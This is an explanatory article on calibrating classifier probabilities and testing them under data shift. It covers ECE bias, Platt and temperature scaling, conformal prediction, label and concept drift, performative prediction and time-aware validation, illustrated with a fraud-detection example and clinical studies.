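Much of the advice on correcting miscalibration goes back to Guo and colleagues, who found an ECE of 4% to 10% in most of the image and text classifiers they tested. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of one 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%, while isotonic regression reduced it to 5.0%. Matrix scaling, an extension of Platt scaling with about 10,000 parameters for 100 classes, raised the ECE to 25.5% because it overfitted the 5,000 calibration images.

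Overconfidence has persisted since then. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, measured an ECE of 9.2% for a standard network on CIFAR-100. In the image networks and the fine-tuned language model whose training they traced, ECE reached its minimum early and then rose while accuracy barely improved. But *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that recent image models are often underconfident, so it is no longer safe to assume that a model is overconfident. One of these models, ConvNeXt, was less well calibrated than older designs on data like its training data, and temperature scaling corrected most of the miscalibration.

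Fraud models usually work on tables of data, where corrections help less. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, ran dozens of corrections on nearly 2,000 combinations of model and dataset. They ranked each method by the share of its competitors that it beat on the Brier score, and entered the uncorrected model as a competitor. For two-class problems:

| Models | Uncorrected model beat | Best correction beat |
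|---|---|---|
| Older models on tables | About 50% | About 60% |
| Recent models on tables | Under 50% | Over 70% |
| Image models | Under 20% | Over 80% |

Smooth curves with two or three parameters did best on average, and methods based on bins often made the scores worse. Manokhin and Grønhaug found that Platt scaling was even less dependable and improved log-loss in only 49.8% of cases. Beta calibration, a related three-parameter method that can bend each end of the curve separately, improved it in 67.1%. Strong models such as CatBoost, a widely used decision-tree method, seldom improved with any correction.

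Some of the disagreement about Platt scaling may come from how software implements it. Berta and colleagues tested two versions. The one fitted to logits was among the best methods overall, but the one fitted directly to probabilities, as in the popular scikit-learn library, made older tabular models worse. A fraud team should fit Platt scaling to logits and keep the original scores unless the next step shows an improvement.

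### Step 4: check the correction on untouched cases

The team now applies the correction to the test set, redraws the reliability diagram and compares the Brier scores before and after. Berta and colleagues explain that this comparison is fair because a correction that uses only the model's scores can't make the model better at separating cases, so any improvement in the Brier score must come from better calibration. The Brier score also penalizes a correction that removes useful distinctions between cases.

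ECE has no such safeguard. Platt scaling reduces model C's ECE to zero, but so does replacing every score with 0.10, which turns C into the useless model A. The Brier score is 0.080 after Platt scaling and 0.090 for model A. The same problem appeared in Manokhin and Grønhaug's comparison of 21 models, where a dummy model that gave every case the average rate came first on a measure related to ECE.

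The improvement has a margin of error too. For each test case, the team subtracts the squared error after correction from the squared error before correction. The standard deviation of these differences, divided by √n, is the standard error of the improvement. For model C and Platt scaling on 1,000 payments, the improvement is 0.020 with a standard error of 0.004, which is clear evidence that the correction helps. If a correction fails, the team can't keep trying others on the same test set until one passes, because choosing a correction by its test results makes the test set part of the fitting.

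### Why ECE is biased

ECE averages the absolute gaps between scores and observed rates, so chance gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. A perfectly calibrated fraud model with 1,000 labelled cases scored near 0.30, split into ten bins of 100, would have an ECE of about 3.7 points. That is close to the 4% at the low end of the range Guo and colleagues found for miscalibrated networks, although most of their test sets were much larger. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times with 200 cases and 15 bins, and the measured error was consistently well above zero. They found that this bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models.

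Binning can also underestimate calibration error, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin can cancel. Kumar and colleagues recalibrated an image classifier and measured an error of about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice that with finer bins. Using more bins therefore reveals more of the real error but also adds more noise. Futami and Fujisawa (2024) derive the number of bins that minimises their bound on the total bias in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*. Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of cases give less biased estimates than bins of equal width.

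A debiased estimator subtracts the part of the squared gap that chance would be expected to produce. Kumar and colleagues analyse one from weather forecasting, which for a band with score s, observed rate ȳ and n cases gives

$$(s-\bar{y})^2 - \frac{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}{n-1}$$

The estimator subtracts the chance term from the squared gap in each band, then averages the results over the bands, weighted by size. If 34 of 100 payments scored at 0.30 are fraudulent, the squared gap is 0.0016 and the chance term is 0.0023. The result is slightly negative, so the four-point gap is no evidence of miscalibration. If 680 of 2,000 are fraudulent, the chance term is only 0.0001, and nearly all of the squared gap remains. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of labels this estimator needs grows with the square root of the number of bands, whereas the number needed for the ordinary estimate grows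 in proportion to the number of bands.

The choice of estimator can change which calibration correction a team chooses. Roelofs and colleagues used different estimators to choose among three corrections for each of ten networks. The usual binned ECE led to the same choice as a more careful reference estimate for three of the networks. Their own estimator, which adds bins as long as the observed rates keep rising from bin to bin, led to the same choice as the reference for seven.

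Other remedies don't rely on one binned number. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) provides a range for the squared version of the error. *V-ECE* (2026) fits a correction on some cases and measures on others how much it would help. A poorly fitted correction can only make that estimate smaller, so noise doesn't create apparent miscalibration. The simplest check uses the existing ECE estimator. The team draws random labels using the model's scores as the true probabilities, computes the ECE, and repeats this 1,000 times. If the real ECE falls well within the simulated range, the result is consistent with calibration.

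### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee about sets of answers, even if the model's probabilities are wrong. The split version works as follows, for a target coverage of 1 − α:

1. Train the model on one part of the data and set aside n labelled cases.
2. Give each of these cases a nonconformity score, which is high when the model did badly. For a classifier, this can be 1 minus the probability it gave to the true label. For a predicted quantity, it can be the size of the error.
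3. Sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest as the cutoff, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
4. For a new case, output every label whose nonconformity score would be at most the cutoff.

Suppose the cutoff for 90% coverage, which is the 451st smallest of the nonconformity scores from 500 payments, is 0.65. A payment with a fraud probability of 0.20 then gets the set {honest}, because "honest" has a score of 0.20, below the cutoff, and "fraud" has a score of 0.80, above it. A payment with a fraud probability of 0.45 gets both labels, so staff know that the model can't rule out either one.

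The n + 1 in step 3 corrects for the finite sample. Using the 90th percentile of the past scores would give slightly less than 90% coverage, because the new case is not among them. With fewer than nine calibration cases, k exceeds n for 90% coverage, and the method must output every possible label. Avoiding this at 99% coverage requires at least 99 cases.

The proof is short. Add the new case's nonconformity score to the n others. If the cases are exchangeable, and the model was fitted without them, the new score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1 (ignoring ties). The set contains the true label exactly when that rank is at most k, so

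$$P\big(y \in C(x)\big) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha$$

The proof uses exchangeability only to show that all ranks are equally likely. If thieves adopt methods that the model handles badly, new scores tend to rank near the top and coverage falls. The rest of the proof does not depend on the model or the distribution of the data. Simeone and Romano (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, therefore call the guarantee distribution-free and finite-sample, meaning that it holds for any distribution and any number of cases.

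However, the guarantee is an average over all cases, so a system can meet it while missing every fraud. The earlier system did this by outputting {honest} for every payment. The team can run the procedure separately for each label or group, but each then needs its own calibration cases, and the team must choose the groups in advance. When inputs vary continuously, no method can guarantee coverage for each individual case from finite data without further assumptions, unless its sets are too large to be useful.

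The 90% coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets, and a team has only one. The coverage the team actually gets varies around 90%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points for 500 calibration cases, 3 points for 99 cases and 9 points for nine.

### Stable data with few labels

A clinic for a rare disease may collect only a few dozen labels a year. If its tests and referrals haven't changed, it can pool the labels from all years. To avoid giving up training cases, it can also divide its patients into ten groups, train on nine, score the tenth, and repeat until every patient has a score from a model that wasn't trained on them. It then fits the correction to these scores and trains the final model on everyone. Pooling data with other clinics helps only if a given score corresponds to the same risk there.

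With so few labels, the correction should have only one or two parameters. The smallest correction fits only b in Platt's formula, which makes the average score match the overall rate. Even this can fit noise. Suppose the model predicts that 22% of 60 patients have the disease, and 18 of them (30%) do. The 95% interval for the true rate is about 20% to 43%, which includes 22%, so the model's prediction may be right.

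The clinic can compromise by counting the model's prediction as a certain number of patients. If it counts as 60, which amounts to assuming the model is typically off by about five points, the corrected rate is (60 × 0.22 + 18)/120 = 26%. As real labels accumulate, they outweigh the prediction. The clinic has to judge whether 60 is the right number, and can base this on how far off the model's predictions were at similar clinics.

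Checking the correction also requires labels. Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching*, trained a language model to decide whether two database entries describe the same thing. On a set of songs with 109 pairs for calibration and 109 for testing, temperature scaling reduced the average ECE from 3.9% to 3.5%. But the ECE after correction had a standard deviation of 1.2 points across runs, so we can't tell from this result whether the correction helped.

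The clinic should therefore report a range with each probability. Venn–Abers prediction, a relative of conformal prediction, produces one automatically. It fits isotonic regression twice with the new patient included, once as if they had the disease and once as if they didn't. The two resulting probabilities are the ends of the range, which is wide when labels are scarce. Manokhin and Grønhaug found that this method made predictions much worse less often than the other corrections they tested, though their datasets were not especially small. The clinic most needs a range when no patient with a similar score has had the disease. If 50 patients scored at 0.01 and none had the disease, the true rate could still be as high as 6%.

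## How changes in the data break calibration

The corrections in the previous section work only while new payments resemble the labelled ones. When the data change, a score of 0.30 can correspond to an actual risk of 0.49, 0.42 or almost any other value. The kind of change determines how inaccurate the scores become and whether the team can correct them without retraining the model.

### Label shift

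Suppose a gang doubles its activity without changing its methods, and fraud rises from 10% to 20% of the scored payments. Bayes' rule splits the odds of fraud (the probability of fraud divided by the probability of honesty) into two factors:

$$\frac{P(\text{fraud}\mid x)}{P(\text{honest}\mid x)} = \frac{P(x\mid \text{fraud})}{P(x\mid \text{honest})}\times\frac{P(\text{fraud})}{P(\text{honest})}$$

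Label shift leaves the first factor alone, because the inputs typical of each label stay the same. The second factor rises from 10/90 to 20/80, which is 2.25 times as high. The odds for every payment therefore rise by a factor of 2.25. If p is the old score, p′ the correct new one, and π and π′ the old and new fraud rates, then

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

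A score of 0.30 has odds of 0.43. Multiplying by 2.25 gives 0.96, which is a probability of 0.49. Among 500 payments in that band, the team will find about 245 frauds instead of 150. Other scores change as follows:

| Old score | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct probability | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.98 |

The correction adds 0.81 (the logarithm of 2.25) to every score on the logit scale, which has the same effect as changing b in Platt scaling. When fraud doubles, the ECE of model B from the first section rises from 0 to 0.09, while its AUC stays at 0.72.

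The derivation treats p as the exact risk for each input, which no real model provides. But Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) prove in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* that the same formula holds for bands of scores. If the inputs typical of fraud don't change, the share of frauds that falls in each band doesn't change either. The formula therefore corrects a crude but calibrated model just as well as an exact one. In their example, two labels start equally common and one rises to 80%. Cases that the old model scores between 0.4 and 0.6 then have true probabilities between 0.73 and 0.86.

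The correction can magnify existing errors. With a factor of 2.25, an error of one percentage point in a score of 0.02 grows to about two points. The team also needs the new fraud rate, so it must either wait for labels or estimate the rate without them.

Label shift can also lower the coverage of prediction sets. When fraud doubles, the coverage of the system that outputs {honest} for every payment falls from 90% to 80%. Podkopaev and Ramdas show that conformal prediction keeps its coverage under label shift if the team sets a separate cutoff for each label, because new frauds are still exchangeable with old ones. This usually makes the sets larger.

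### Covariate shift

Now suppose the payments scored at 0.30 are half shop purchases, of which 10% are fraudulent, and half online purchases, of which 50% are. The model is calibrated, because the average of the two rates is 0.30. If the mix moves to 20% shop and 80% online, the fraud rate at this score becomes

$$0.2 \times 0.10 + 0.8 \times 0.50 = 0.42$$

although each kind of purchase is exactly as risky as before. The error of 12 points is the change in the mix (0.3) times the difference between the two rates (0.4).

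Covariate shift breaks calibration only where the model gives the same score to cases with different risks. A model that gave shop purchases 0.10 and online purchases 0.50 would stay calibrated when the mix of purchases changed. If both groups share a score of 0.30, recalibrating it to 0.42 works until the mix changes again, while adding an input that separates the groups fixes the problem permanently.

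A higher fraud rate alone is therefore no reason to apply the odds correction. In this example, the overall rate rises from 30% to 42%, so a team that assumed label shift would multiply the odds by 1.69, changing the exact model's correct scores of 0.10 and 0.50 to 0.16 and 0.63.

Podkopaev and Ramdas expect covariate shift to be harder to correct than label shift. Correcting label shift requires only the new rate of each label, but correcting covariate shift requires an estimate of how much the frequency of each combination of inputs has changed. The usual corrections also assume that every kind of new case occurred in the old data, so they fail for a new type of payment, which has no old cases to reweight.

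### Concept drift

Concept drift can change the true risk while leaving the inputs and scores unchanged, as in Solozobov's loan simulation. Suppose thieves learn to imitate ordinary purchases. Model B still assigns a fraud probability of 0.05 to 800 payments and 0.30 to 200, but the first group now contains 80 frauds instead of 40, and the second contains 20 instead of 60.

The overall fraud rate is still 10%, so it doesn't reveal the change. The ECE has risen to 0.08, close to the 0.09 that label shift produced, but this change is much more harmful because the model's scores no longer separate fraud from real purchases. Both bands now have a fraud rate of 10%, and the AUC has fallen from 0.72 to 0.50. Recalibration can only turn model B into the useless model A, so the team has to retrain, perhaps with new inputs that distinguish the imitations from real purchases.

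### When the model changes the data

People react to a model's scores, and their reactions can change the data. Thieves avoid payments that attract high scores, and doctors treat patients whose predicted risk is high. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo and colleagues give a mathematical account of this. They write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that arises when a model with parameters θ is in use, and define its performative risk as the average loss on those cases:

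$$PR(\theta) = E_{z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

Retraining changes the model, and the new model changes the data, so the model needs retraining again. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that result from its use gives the same model.

Suppose that higher fraud scores drive thieves away from some type of payment, so that a score of s makes its fraud rate 0.40 − 0.5s. A score of 0.40 reduces the rate to 0.20. When the team retrains the model, the score drops to 0.20, so thieves return and the rate rises to 0.30. Further rounds of retraining give rates of 0.25 and 0.275, and the score eventually settles at 0.267, where it equals the fraud rate. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey, describes stability as predictions being calibrated to the outcomes they induce, not to past data.

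If thieves react more strongly, retraining may never settle. With a rate of 0.60 − 1.2s, where s is the score, a starting score of 0.30 leads to 0.24, then 0.31, then 0.23, and the swings keep growing. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved upward everywhere by at least a minimum amount) and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may not converge.

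A stable model also may not have the lowest performative risk. In the first example, the stable score of 0.267 has a Brier score of 0.196. A score of 0.325 overstates the resulting fraud rate by nine percentage points but has a lower Brier score, 0.189, because it deters more fraud and so makes outcomes less uncertain.

A prediction can also help cause the outcome it predicts. For example, a lender may charge more interest when the predicted risk is higher, and the larger instalments may make borrowers default more often. If a risk score of s leads to a default rate of 0.10 + 0.6s, a score of 0.25 is perfectly calibrated, although only 10% of the same borrowers would default if their score were zero. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that influence the data in this way and still make predictions that are computationally indistinguishable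 from the true outcomes. It then discusses whether such predictors have any value.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can harm patients and still discriminate well after deployment. Suppose two equally large groups of patients, one with slow-growing tumours and one with fast-growing tumours, all get a demanding treatment, and 80% of the first group and 40% of the second survive. A model correctly predicts these rates. Doctors then stop giving the treatment to the second group because their predicted survival is low, and their survival falls to 20%. The AUC rises from 0.71 to 0.80 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart. Retraining on the new data would lower the second group's predicted survival to 20%, which would seem to justify withholding the treatment.

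Checking calibration before retraining would reveal the drop from 40% to 20%. But van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for decisions. If patients with a predicted survival of 40% survive at that rate both with and without the model, using it hasn't changed their outcomes.

After a model is deployed, a calibration check measures the combined effect of its scores and people's reactions to them. Suppose a hospital model gives a group of patients a 30% risk of sepsis, and doctors respond with early treatment that prevents two-thirds of the cases. Only 10% develop sepsis, so the model seems to overstate the risk by 20 percentage points, although it was right about untreated patients. If the hospital recalibrates the score to 10%, doctors may stop treating the group early, and the risk would return to 30%. *Advanced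 cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, a study protocol, raises a similar concern that using T-MACS, an algorithm for assessing emergency patients, can change both the mix of patients and the relation between their test results and outcomes.

To tell a successful intervention from a bad model, an analyst needs cases in which nobody acted on the score. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that Perdomo and colleagues' framework has no such cases, so it cannot define the effect of introducing a model. As an alternative, the paper discusses predicting what would happen without the system. In one of its settings, retraining doesn't change that prediction, though the prediction doesn't minimise performative risk. The fraud team could estimate it from a small random share of payments that staff handle without seeing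 the scores.

### Experiments with shifted data

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran what they believed was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of how well methods for estimating uncertainty work on shifted data. They trained networks on two collections of clean photographs, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes), then distorted the test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths. They also used 37 million records from the advertising company Criteo to predict whether people would click on an advert. They replaced categorical values in these records, such as codes, with random ones to imitate categories that appear and disappear over time.

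They compared uncorrected networks with temperature scaling, fitted on unshifted data, and with ensembles, which average the outputs of ten networks trained from different random starting points. This table gives the median ECE over the shifted versions of each dataset, with the upper quartile in brackets:

| Data | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.7% (28.8%) | 4.9% (18.0%) | 3.7% (11.0%) |
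| ImageNet | 10.2% (16.4%) | 7.2% (12.9%) | 3.2% (5.3%) |
| Criteo | 9.7% (13.5%) | 11.3% (14.9%) | 10.0% (14.1%) |

Calibration worsened for every method as the shift grew stronger. Snoek and Nado (2020), two of the researchers, wrote in a summary for Google that temperature scaling "often made things worse on shifted data". The table supports this for Criteo but not for the photographs, where temperature scaling still helped, though less than an ensemble did.

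Criteo is the closest of the three to the fraud model, with two classes and many categorical inputs. On Criteo, ensembles had a better AUC and Brier score at most levels of shift, but their ECE was no better than a single uncorrected network's. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and averages the results, had the lowest median ECE at 8.5%. However, replacing categories at random is only a rough imitation of how real customers or thieves change.

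Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested more realistic shifts. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, including wildlife photographs from new locations, mammograms from different scanners and tissue samples stained by different procedures. Models fine-tuned from foundation models, which had learned from very large image collections, were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch. Ensembles of three models were better calibrated than single models.

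For a single model, the most effective correction was to add photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the calibration set, about one for every ten ordinary images. This improved calibration under shift even for medical images, and plain temperature scaling with the textures did at least as well as a method designed for shifted data. Without the textures, none of the corrections held up as well.

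The improvement often came with worse calibration on unshifted images, probably because fitting the correction with unrelated images makes it lower the model's confidence in general, which helps only when accuracy has fallen. Among the training methods, combining label smoothing and entropy regularisation, which both discourage extreme probabilities, gave the lowest uncorrected ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. But once the researchers applied a correction after training, no method was consistently better than ordinary training.

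In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) report much worse results for satellite and aerial images. They tested 16 encoders, most of them pretrained networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. They kept each encoder fixed, trained a linear classifier on its output for four datasets, and added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images. On clean images, the average ECE was below 4%. At the third of five levels of cloud, accuracy fell from 84% to 34%, and the encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images had an average ECE of 40.0%.

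Temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clean images, left that calibration error essentially unchanged at 40.3%. For encoders pretrained on everyday photographs, the error rose from 24.1% to 25.1%. The fitted temperature reflects how overconfident a model is on clean images, and these models were barely overconfident without cloud. A classifier based on Gaussian processes roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, to 10.8%. Clean images were also a poor guide for choosing an encoder, because the ranking by ECE on clean images had almost no relation to the ranking under cloud.

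### Why the findings on ensembles and pretrained models differ

An ensemble helps when its members make different mistakes, because their average is then less confident on difficult cases. Ovadia and colleagues trained every network in full from a different starting point, and Roschewitz and colleagues combined separately trained models, often of different designs. Lehmann and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and retrained only the final linear classifier, five times. If clouds distort the encoder's output, all five classifiers receive the same distorted numbers. These ensembles helped somewhat at the third level of cloud, but the one using the Prithvi encoder made calibration worse at the fifth.

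Averaging can also worsen calibration. An ensemble's confidence in its top answer is never higher than the average confidence of its members, and it is lower whenever they disagree about the answer. If each member is calibrated on ordinary data, the ensemble tends to be underconfident there. This explains why earlier studies, which Roschewitz and colleagues cite as contradictory, found that ensembles are not always better calibrated than their members. It also fits their own results, in which calibrating the members before averaging gave better calibration under shift, while calibrating the finished ensemble usually gave better calibration on unshifted data. Adding textures to the calibration set often made ensembles worse, perhaps because it further lowered confidence that averaging had already reduced.

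The findings on pretrained models conflict less than they seem, because the studies made different comparisons. Roschewitz and colleagues compared fine-tuned foundation models with models trained from scratch. Lehmann and colleagues mainly compared pretrained encoders with one another, and found that pretraining on satellite images gave no more protection than pretraining on everyday photographs. Their one encoder without pretraining, which used random filters, had the highest ECE under the heaviest cloud. They never fine-tuned an encoder, so their results don't show how fine-tuned encoders would behave. Their artificial clouds also reduced accuracy far more than a new scanner or location typically would.

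### Calibration drift in lending and medicine

Lending data show a much more correctable failure. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of model on 134,804 Lending Club loans from 2013 and tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016. The default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%. On the 2016 loans, the models' AUC was between 0.62 and 0.66, slightly higher than on the 2013 loans, but their ECE was between 7.1% and 8.1%, about the same size as the 7.7-point rise in the default rate.

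They then added one constant to every logit, chosen so that the average prediction matched the 2016 default rate. This correction has the same form as the odds correction, and it reduced the ECE to between 0.5% and 2.9%. A lender could not have made it at the time, because it uses loan outcomes that take years to observe. The improvement shows that most of the error came from a shift in the overall level of the scores.

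Label shift would produce this pattern, but other explanations remain possible. When tested on 2016 loans, models trained on other 2016 loans had an AUC only 0.008 to 0.016 higher than models trained on 2013 loans, which is evidence against large concept drift. Smaller drift could have gone undetected. When the researchers altered labels to simulate drift, their test responded clearly only to the strongest version, which changed 9.2% of the labels, and only for random forests. The dataset also omits loans whose outcome was still open, so early defaults may be overrepresented among the newer loans, and some of the rise in defaults may not be real.

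Hospital models have drifted in the opposite direction. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes work by Davis and colleagues, who trained several kinds of model to predict kidney injury in patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them on admissions up to 2012. The AUC stayed near 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk. The share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. If label shift were the only change, a predicted risk of 0.30 would have corresponded to an actual risk of 0.25 by the end of the period. But patients also became older, and more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes, so several kinds of change probably occurred together.

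The same paper reports a larger failure in EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average prediction rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. Label shift alone can't explain this, because if fewer patients died but the inputs typical of each outcome stayed the same, a model that ranks patients well would have predicted fewer deaths. It seems that patients' recorded risk factors worsened while surgery became safer for patients with the same risk factors, which is concept drift.

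Moving a model to a new hospital can have a similar effect to the passage of time. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* tested a thyroid-cancer model on patients from another area. The AUC was close to 0.90, but only 61 cases occurred for every 100 the model predicted. The calibration slope, the value of a from fitting Platt's formula to the new patients, was 0.30. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a value this low means the scores were far too extreme.

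A simple model does not reliably stay calibrated when the data change. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review, cites a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression kept a calibration slope of about 1 on later patients, while decision-tree ensembles had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93. But it cites another study, of dialysis patients, in which logistic regression had a slope of 1.57.

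*Validation is not enough* followed several clinical AI systems after deployment and found that calibration consistently deteriorated earlier and further than discrimination. This deterioration was more strongly associated with changes in how hospitals produced the data than with changes in the patients. Missing inputs, late data and changes in which inputs were available often appeared before calibration worsened. This association doesn't prove that record-keeping caused the problem, but hospitals can watch for missing and late inputs without waiting for labels.

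## Choosing a test for stable and for changing data

The loan and hospital models in the previous section failed on cases that arose after their training period. A test on held-out cases from the training period would have missed those failures, however many cases it used. How well a test on past data predicts future performance depends on how the team divides the data into training and test cases.

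Suppose the fraud team gets labels each month for 500 payments of one type, and the fraud rate among them rises by one percentage point a month, from 25% in January to 36% in December. The model simply scores every such payment with the average fraud rate in its training data. December's labels arrive at the end of February, so the team then trains the model on the whole year and starts using it in March. The score is 30.5%, but the fraud rate has reached 39%, so the model understates the risk by 8.5 percentage points. A good test would have predicted roughly that error.

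### Tests that ignore the calendar

For a random hold-out, the team shuffles the year's payments, trains the model on 80% of them and tests it on the other 20%. Both parts contain payments from every month and have a fraud rate of about 30.5%, so the measured error is about zero. This correctly estimates how the model would do on more payments from the same year. The estimate would also be correct for next March if the payments were exchangeable.

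Cross-validation makes better use of a small number of labels. The team shuffles the payments, divides them into K equal folds (usually ten), and tests each fold with a model trained on the others, as the clinic did with its groups of patients. It then averages the results. This estimates nearly the same quantity as a random hold-out, which is again about zero here, but the average covers K models, each trained on slightly fewer cases than the final one.

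Blocked cross-validation skips the shuffling, so each fold is an unbroken period such as a month. When the team leaves out January, the other months average 31%, and the model overstates January's rate by 6 points. It understates December's rate by 6 points when December is left out, and the errors for all twelve months average zero. A variant called hv-blocked cross-validation also drops the training cases just before and after the test block, because those cases may closely resemble the ones in the block.

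Blocked cross-validation estimates a model's error on a gap in a record when data from both sides of the gap are available. It is useful for stationary data in which neighbouring cases are related, such as payments that come in bursts. It simulates forecasting poorly because most of the training sets include months later than the test block.

### Tests that follow the calendar

The simplest alternative is a single split by date. If the team trains on January to June and tests on July to December, the model predicts a rate of 27.5%, but the average rate in the test period is 33.5%, an error of 6 points. This test estimates what the team wants to know, which is how a model trained up to one date does over the following months, but it gives only one sample. Splitting just before a sudden change can give a very different result from splitting just after it.

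Rolling-origin testing, also called walk-forward testing, repeats the split at several dates:

1. Choose a cutoff date and train on cases from before it.
2. Leave out a gap, then test on the next period.
3. Move the cutoff forward by one period and repeat.
4. Report the result for each cutoff as well as the average.

With a growing window, each round trains on all the data up to the cutoff, while a sliding window uses only the most recent cases, such as the last three months. Either way, the test estimates the performance of a retraining routine, not of one particular model, so the team should test with the window it will use in practice.

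For the rolling tests in this table, the cutoffs fall at the ends of June, July, August and September, and each test month begins two months after the cutoff:

| Design | Measured error, in points |
|---|---|
| Random hold-out or ordinary cross-validation | About 0 |
| Blocked cross-validation, by month | −6.0 to +6.0, averaging 0 |
| Train on January–June, test on July–December | 6.0 |
| Rolling origin, growing window | 5.5, 6.0, 6.5, 7.0 |
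| Rolling origin, three-month window | 4.0 each time |
| Actual error in March, trained on the whole year | 8.5 |

The growing window's error increases by half a point with each cutoff. If the team extends that pattern to a cutoff at the end of December, it predicts an error of 8.5 points, which matches the actual error. The team can also see that a three-month window would halve the error. A single split by date would not have shown the upward trend or the advantage of the shorter window.

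Prequential testing applies the same idea one case at a time. The model predicts a case, the team scores the prediction once the label is known, and the model then learns from that case. The statistician Philip Dawid introduced the name, which joins "predictive" and "sequential", in *Statistical Theory: The Prequential Approach* (1984). He argued that the main purpose of statistical work is to forecast what comes next, and that a forecaster should be judged only on the forecasts it issued and the outcomes that followed. Such a record is valid whether or not the data are stationary, because it describes what happened. Using it to predict how the system will do next year requires an assumption about how future data will relate to past data.

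A prequential average covers a system's whole history, including its early mistakes. Celik and Vanschoren (2020), in *Adaptation Strategies for Automated Machine Learning on Evolving Data*, therefore tested on chunks of cases instead of single ones, which penalises early mistakes less. Giving recent cases more weight, or averaging over a sliding window, also brings the average closer to current performance. Imbrea (2021), in *Automated Machine Learning Techniques for Data Streams*, describes the periodic hold-out, which regularly sets aside a fresh sample that the model never trains on.

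### Why the gap should match the label delay

*Evaluating time series forecasting models* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič, 2019) describes a gap between training and test periods as a way to make the two more independent. Late labels are a stronger reason to leave a gap. At the end of June, the fraud team has complete labels only for payments made by the end of April, so a model that goes live in July can't learn from later payments. But when the team runs its test a year later, the database contains every label, and it is easy to train on June and test on July by mistake. If the team recalibrates to the latest month's fraud rate, that test will show an error of one point, but the error in real use would be three points.

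The gap should also include any other delay, such as a month for legal review. The test period should last as long as the model will stay in use. If the company replaces its model every quarter, a model trained on labels up to April will score payments made from July to September, three to five months after its latest training cases.

Splitting the data at the right dates doesn't remove every leak. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data for detecting attacks on industrial control systems, lists several that can remain. Analysts may rescale inputs using averages from the whole dataset, choose alarm thresholds on the test data, or build inputs from time windows that straddle the boundary. In the fraud example, an input such as "number of disputes on this card" must count only the disputes received by the day of the payment.

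### How a random split leaks the future

A random split can make a useless model look good. Suppose that each month a new gang sets up a shop, makes 40 fraudulent payments through it and disappears. The company also scores 960 payments at established shops each month, and 60 of those payments are fraudulent. The model gives each payment the fraud rate that its shop had in the training data. For an unknown shop, it uses the rate for established shops, which is 60/960, or 0.0625.

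A random 80/20 split puts about 32 of each gang's payments in the training set and 8 in the test set. The gang's shop appears in the training set, so the model gives those 8 payments a score of 1. In real use, next month's gang will have a shop that isn't in the training set.

| Test | Score for gang payments | AUC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.056 |
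| Following month | 0.0625 | 0.50 | 0.0375 | 0.091 |

In the random test, the model looks perfectly calibrated and catches 40% of frauds with certainty. In the following month, it gives every payment the same score, which is too low. Blocked cross-validation would have revealed this leak, because each gang operates within one month, but not the leak in the earlier example of a steady rise, where the training data include later months.

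Overlapping inputs create a similar leak in forecasting. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) examined neural networks that predict from windows of consecutive values. If an analyst cuts the series into windows before splitting it into training and test sets, the same values can appear in both sets. In the worst configuration the paper reports, with ten-fold cross-validation, this leak lowered the measured error by 19%, from 2.09 to 1.68.

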